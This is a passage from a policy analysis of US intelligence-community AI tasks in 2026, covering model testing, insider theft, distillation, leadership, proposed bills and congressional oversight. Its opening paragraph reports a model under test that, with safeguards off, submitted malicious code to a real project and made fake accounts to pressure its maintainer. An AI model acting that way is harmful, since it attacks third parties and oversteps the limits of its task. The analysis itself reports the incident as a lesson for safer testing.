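Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the British institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. American testers face the same danger because developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. An isolated network would have prevented the incident, but some abilities are hard to measure without internet access. Later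 in 2026, NIST published CAISI's draft practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

### Theft, insiders and distillation

Testing an American model carefully does little good if a foreign government can steal it and remove its safeguards. The Action Plan (p. 12) recommends helping developers protect themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 made this recommendation an order, with partnerships due by 3 October 2026.

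In NSM-25, President Biden listed the main ways foreign actors could obtain American AI secrets: research collaborations, investments, insiders and cyber espionage. He told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would reveal how a company trains its models. An investor with a board seat may learn more from a company presentation than a hacker would from reading the company's email.

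The clearest insider case so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Over about a year, he copied thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links them together for training, while building ties with technology companies in China. The documents would have helped a competitor build the computing systems to train its own models. He took no model weights, and limits on copying large files, which protect weights, would not have stopped him.

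Intelligence agencies could warn a company that a foreign firm is courting one of its engineers. The company can see which files he opens but not whom he meets abroad. After a warning, it would need to act without exposing the agency's source or treating every employee with Chinese relatives as a suspect. Such blanket suspicion would be unjust and would drive away people the laboratories need.

Companies also have to be willing to report what they know. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that OpenAI had not told the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The executives may well have been right, but the FBI and NSA are better able to check for such a link.

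A company can distill a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Developers usually forbid this in their terms of service, though some permit it for paying customers within limits. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

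That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also generate, so the pattern shows up only when someone compares many accounts. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main stage of training, but it can be very useful at the end, when developers teach a model to reason through problems and use tools. It would therefore help a company already good at training models much more than a beginner.

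Accusations of distillation deserve some caution because they come from companies that benefit if the government restricts their Chinese competitors. Each developer also sees only the traffic on its own service. A partnership with intelligence agencies could contribute most here, because the NSA might be able to confirm who controlled the accounts involved, or notice that the same buyer was using three American models at once.

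Trump's June order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims but gives no agency a specific task to achieve it. The order does require safeguards for models that developers hand over for testing, which are needed because a government facility holding several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

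On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put DNI Jay Clayton in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. The order on testing, issued four months earlier, had not mentioned the DNI. Clayton now leads broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

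*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has been mostly well received in Washington. Using existing law is faster than waiting for Congress, but the June ban on Fable shows how awkward it can be when the law was written for something else.

Clayton has relevant experience outside intelligence. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The DNI's position also has advantages for the job. The DNI can see secret reports on foreign AI projects and attempts to steal American ones, shares responsibility for much of NSPM-11, and could merge the intelligence agencies' analyses with the Commerce Department's.

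The main objection is that the DNI is supposed to tell the president the truth even when it is inconvenient for the president's policies. Suppose Clayton's task force recommends light rules because China is close behind, and IC analysts then conclude that China has fallen a year behind. Clayton, as head of the IC, would have a personal reason to doubt their report. He might still treat it fairly, but readers outside the IC could no longer be sure of that, and the analysts might start to guess what he wanted to hear.

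Most AI policy also has little to do with espionage. An intelligence chief is an odd choice to settle questions about jobs, schools or consumer protection, and officials used to classified work may keep things secret out of habit. Foreign governments that the United States wants as AI customers could also be uneasy about buying models whose rules come from the head of American intelligence.

Clayton has less authority over testing than his new role suggests, because CAISI and the nuclear testers are outside the intelligence community. He can coordinate the testing offices as long as the president supports him, but he can't order most of them to test a model.

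The task force could reduce the conflict of interest fairly easily. If someone else signed off on the IC's assessments of foreign AI while Clayton ran domestic policy, analysts could disagree with the policy without contradicting their boss. A chair from Commerce or the White House science office would avoid the conflict altogether, but would have less access to intelligence.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

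Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that it already works to a considerable degree. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the government early access to their models since 2024, and other leading companies joined later. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours having laboratories share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models have substantially new abilities. This would need no new law. The institute warned that a well-intentioned regulatory "choke point" would become a political tool for a later administration.

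CNAS (2025) expected voluntary information sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness. A developer that is far ahead loses little by waiting two weeks for testing, but it loses much more when a competitor is about to release something similar, which is when a dangerous model is most likely to go untested.

In 2026, however, the large developers mostly cooperated, and the government obtained a delay and a withdrawal without any law that clearly allowed it to demand them. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one without it. Informal pressure avoids the courts as long as companies prefer not to sue. So the practical choice may be between compulsion under published rules and under secret ones, and the free-market worry about political abuse applies more strongly to secret rules.

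Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
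| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Anthropic circulated its own weaker draft, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary bans like the one in June. But it is difficult to prove from a test score that a catastrophe is imminent, and the model may already be in use by the time the danger is obvious.

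The bills would move authority from the NSA back towards Commerce, where Biden had put it. Commerce can publish its reasons and defend them in court more easily than an intelligence agency can. Commerce would still need the NSA's and the Energy Department's secret tests, and a judge reviewing a ban would need some way to examine them. A law might face a First Amendment challenge if courts treat a model's code or answers as speech, so it would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

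Compulsory tests would be worth having on those terms, particularly if they covered the most capable open-weight models, which the present scheme leaves out. But the proposals' slow timing is a serious weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Models went from partial success against a weakly defended network (Mythos Preview) to consistent success against a hardened one (the Astra models) in less than half that time.

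## Can outsiders tell whether the tasks are being done?

Outsiders can check very little of what the intelligence agencies do under the Action Plan, though they can check much of the Commerce Department's work because it publishes test results and draft standards. The few outsiders who can see the agencies' classified work are mainly members and staff of Congress's two intelligence committees. Some of what they learn reaches the public through the committees' bills and reports.

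### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center compared all 103 of the plan's recommendations with the public record as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The auditors gave credit only for progress that the public can verify. A "completed" output means that an agency issued something, such as guidance or a purchasing portal, whether or not it works well. For example, the auditors praised the General Services Administration's (GSA) new tools for buying AI, but noted that GAO had found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

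The Wilson Center correctly concluded that most of the recommendations had progressed, but nearly all of those are only "partly implemented", and a first draft or a request for comments can be enough to qualify for that group.

This method works badly for secret tasks. If DOD and ODNI had finished a comparison of AI adoption and kept it classified, it would count the same as one nobody had started. The method can also be too generous. The Wilson Center cites NSPM-11 and NSPM-12, along with CAISI's evaluations, as the strongest public evidence of progress on national security. But NSPM-11 is mostly a list of instructions, and an order to form partnerships with AI developers is weak evidence that those partnerships exist.

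The totals cover the whole plan, so they don't show how the twelve intelligence tasks are doing. Here is a rough sorting of those tasks by the public evidence for each:

| Public evidence | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Published results | Testing American frontier models; testing adversaries' AI systems |
| A draft or part of the work | Data-centre security standards; building national security tests for AI |
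| A presidential order, but no known result | Protecting AI developers; collecting intelligence on foreign AI; sharing AI vulnerabilities; recruiting researchers |
| Nothing that settles the question | Comparing AI adoption; the assurance standard; DOD's toolkits; the IC's help with chip enforcement |

The published results and the draft standards came from CAISI and its parent agency, neither of which belongs to the IC. The sorting therefore reflects whether agencies publish their work more than whether they do the work.

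### The NSPM-11 deadlines

NSPM-11 at least gives outsiders dates to check. Nine of its products involve the DNI or the IC and were due by 3 September or 3 October 2026. The status of all nine is unknown, but this isn't evidence of failure, because officials could have finished most of them without telling anyone outside government.

| Product | Due | DNI's part | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
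| Computing roadmap | 3 September | Coordinates | Budget requests or building contracts |
| AI governance policy | 3 September | Advises, with other IC heads | The policy, if officials release it |
| Faster purchasing | 3 October | Shares the lead | Agencies getting new models sooner |
| Partnerships with AI companies | 3 October | Shares the lead | Company announcements |
| Data and model exchanges | 3 October | Shares the lead | Almost nothing |
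| Training curriculum | 3 October | Shares the lead | Course notices or contracts |
| Risk and assurance strategy | 3 October | Shares the lead | The strategy, after a White House review |
| Standard test methods | 3 October | Shares the lead | Whatever officials choose to publish |
| Talent reserve | 3 October | Advises | Recruitment notices |

Only the risk and assurance strategy was plainly meant for publication. Officials had 120 days to write it, but the White House set no time limit for the review that must come before publication, so they could have finished it on time and still not have published it by December.

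The missing governance policy may be late, or officials may have decided to keep it inside government. Someone on an intelligence committee could find out which by asking them.

### Who can see the classified work

The intelligence committees can see the most. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the committee's detailed budget recommendations in a classified annex, which any senator may read under Senate rules. The public sees little more than the total request of $81.9 billion, the same as the year before.

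These reports are one of the few places where people with access to secret programmes comment publicly on how those programmes are going. In August 2026 the senators wrote that they had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government deals with leading AI companies about foreign spying. More than a year earlier, the Action Plan had recommended helping those companies. The NSPM-11 deadline for partnerships was still two months away when the senators wrote, so the gap may have narrowed since.

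The committees' access has limits. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that House members complained in the bill about "opaqueness" in the IC's budget documents and wrote that a significant amount of money does not appear in the papers agencies send to Congress. Agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one part of the IC has ever received a clean audit. Committees may therefore be unable to get a reliable figure for what an agency spends on language models.

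Committee members can also prevent each other from raising a subject. Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the classified annex in May 2026 about intelligence activities that worried him. The chairman ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden said he could not recall this happening in his more than 25 years on the committee. It is not publicly known whether the amendments concerned AI.

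Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can read classified records, interview staff and report problems to Congress. One could therefore check whether an agency tested a model before using it. The House bill would give the IC's inspector general the same law enforcement powers as those in cabinet departments. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued that such powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner. They would help in a case of fraud or destroyed evidence, but an inspector reviewing an AI system probably has more need of staff who understand how models fail.

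GAO can examine intelligence programmes when a committee asks it to. In their August report, the senators ordered a GAO audit of how well the IC supports the vetting of Chinese students and researchers who apply for visas. They could order a similar audit of the NSPM-11 products. GAO could then report in an unclassified summary how many were finished, even if the products stayed secret.

### What Congress wants agencies to report

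The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 is already in force as part of Public Law 119-60, the defence act that the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes. Section 6604 contains the intelligence act's ban on DeepSeek. The act also requires briefings on technology adoption, the first due on 18 December, but these go to congressional committees, not the public.

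The fiscal 2027 proposals go much further on AI. The Senate committee approved its bill on 20 May 2026 by 14 votes to 3, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a separate version on 20 July. Both were still bills in August. These are the Senate provisions that matter most here:

| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 603 | Write the IC's analytic tradecraft standards into law |
| 612 | Extend the DeepSeek ban to products from many other listed Chinese companies |
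| 701 | Start a three-year NSA pilot for sharing threat intelligence with frontier AI developers |
| 702 | Make the DNI review the IC's use of AI in lethal targeting and report to the committees |
| 703 | Require a review of labels on AI-generated intelligence, and new guidance on AI agents |
| 704 | Open an NSA test-bed to outside researchers, including for tests before a model's release |
| 705 | Require recurring reports on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them |
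| 706 | Require labels on AI outputs used for lethal targeting |
| 707 and 708 | Fund no new office, but direct IARPA to study accidental escalation and how hostile AI systems might interact with the IC's own |
| 709 | Require a DNI risk analysis at least 90 days before Commerce licenses an AI export |
| 710 | Make the NSA evaluate how well the government's process for handling software flaws works for AI |
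| 711 | Ban models found to have generated sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images of adults, unless someone fixes the problem |

Senator Mark Kelly led several of the AI measures. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, published by his office, presents them as a way to make the IC's use of AI more transparent, including in decisions that could kill people.

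Section 705 would improve oversight the most, because the committees would hear about a new use before it started. But it covers only "novel" uses, and an agency might decide that a tool for drafting assessments is just a better version of its old search tool and leave it out of the report.

Section 710 addresses whether to report an AI flaw or keep it for spying, which the Action Plan and Trump's June order left open. But the NSA would be evaluating a process in which it has a strong stake, so Congress may want a second opinion.

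Section 603 would partly make up for the loss of Biden's order on analytic integrity. If the tradecraft standards became law, a future DNI could not drop the requirement to describe sources and explain uncertainty, whether a person or an AI model wrote the first draft.

The export analyses in section 709 would be unusually open, because the committee wants them unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. They would also be a lot of work, since ODNI would have to finish about two a week if Commerce granted 100 relevant licences a year and each needed its own analysis.

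The House bill would write the post of IC chief AI officer into law. Federal News Network reported in July that no statute establishes the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. If the post is empty, nobody is there to carry out some of the IC's AI rules. House members also promised to "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, but the public text of their bill gives no amount.

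Nearly all of these reports would go to the committees in private. The public would benefit mainly when a member of Congress objected to something and was allowed to say so.

### Does ODNI have enough people?

ODNI had nearly 1,850 employees when then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced a restructuring called "ODNI 2.0" in August 2025, according to *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* (Peterson, 2025). Officials expected it to save more than $700 million a year. The current headcount is classified, but it was probably fewer than 1,000 after the second round of cuts in July 2026, according to The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026).

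That estimate is consistent with a 40 percent cut from 1,850 people, which leaves 1,110, followed by a further 30 percent cut, which leaves about 780. The true number could be higher if the second cut was never completed, since Clayton later tried to bring some employees back. No public source shows how many of those who left worked on AI.

ODNI also had three leaders during the 120 days that NSPM-11 allowed for its October products. Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June. Gabbard's resignation was due to take effect on 19 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief* (2026). Bill Pulte then ran the office until Clayton was sworn in on 3 August, the date given in ODNI's *Leadership*. Gabbard therefore had 14 days, Pulte 45 and Clayton 61. The day after the October deadline, Trump also put Clayton in charge of his AI task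 force.

A small ODNI has a reasonable argument behind it. Clayton told senators in July that the office should work like a corporate board, setting priorities and settling disputes while the agencies run operations, MeriTalk reported. Republicans in Congress welcomed the cuts and said lawmakers had designed the office to be lean. A small staff can also agree on a policy faster.

But writing a common curriculum, a risk strategy and standard tests for 18 organisations is the kind of coordination that Clayton wants ODNI to do. The work requires people who know both AI and the agencies, and if ODNI lacks them, the NSA or DOD may end up doing most of it. Section 303 of the Senate bill would shrink ODNI's role further by removing the legal basis for the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit and for the IC's chief data officer, who has duties under Directive 505.

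Because the budget request is flat, new AI spending has to come from other programmes or from extra appropriations. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate committee, said in July that the intelligence agencies needed around $40 billion in supplemental funds, partly because of shortfalls his staff had found.

Outsiders can't easily track the recruitment of AI specialists because the IC doesn't publish a count of them. Security clearances are one bottleneck. The senators wrote that clearances for new staff had become faster, but they also endorsed a December 2025 GAO report that found ODNI's data, including data on clearance times, had serious reliability problems. Clearances may be faster, but the figures needed to confirm this are doubtful.

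The senators want leading AI researchers to get faster clearances or one-time access to particular secrets. They also want annual reports on people given access to intelligence outside the normal vetting process. These aims conflict slightly. If ODNI skipped some checks, an outside expert could help within days, but it could also become easier for a foreign spy service to gain access.

Section 605 of the Senate bill would let IC employees spend time at technology companies and then return to their agencies. This would avoid the problem of getting security clearances for outsiders, but it would temporarily take people away from short-staffed offices, and some might stay in industry, where the pay is better.

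### After the annual reports

Trump's repeal of NSM-25 ended the yearly reports on whether agencies had carried out its tasks. The public lost less than it might seem, because Biden's memorandum called for those reports to go to the president through the national security adviser and gave Congress no right to them.

Other recurring reports also ended. CAISI's predecessor was supposed to summarise its safety tests of frontier models for the president every year, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The coordination group had to report to the national security adviser every year on how well agencies' AI systems worked together.

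Still, a written report is useful to people who don't receive it at first. A congressional committee can request it, an inspector general can compare it with what happened, and historians may eventually get it declassified. If nobody has to record which tasks are finished, an official can truthfully tell Congress that no such record exists.

The case for lighter reporting is that the people who write reports on AI are often the same people who should be buying, testing and teaching it. Under NSM-25, some agencies' reports had to go to the president twice. Section 616 of the Senate bill would also reduce reporting by repealing reports and briefings that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. Wyden, by contrast, called the bill as a whole a "dramatic retreat" from oversight, though his written objections concerned matters such as Senate confirmation of senior officials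 and whistleblower protection.

Cutting duplicate reports makes sense, but having no progress report at all saves little time. If ten people at ODNI spent two months a year on one, that would take about 0.2 percent of the working time of the office's 780 staff. The other agencies would have to contribute, but most of them must track their own deadlines anyway.

A much shorter report from the White House to Congress would be enough. For each product due under NSPM-11, it could list the completion date, the office responsible and the reason for any delay. Most of that could be public, because a foreign spy would learn almost nothing from knowing when officials finished a training course or a purchasing rule.
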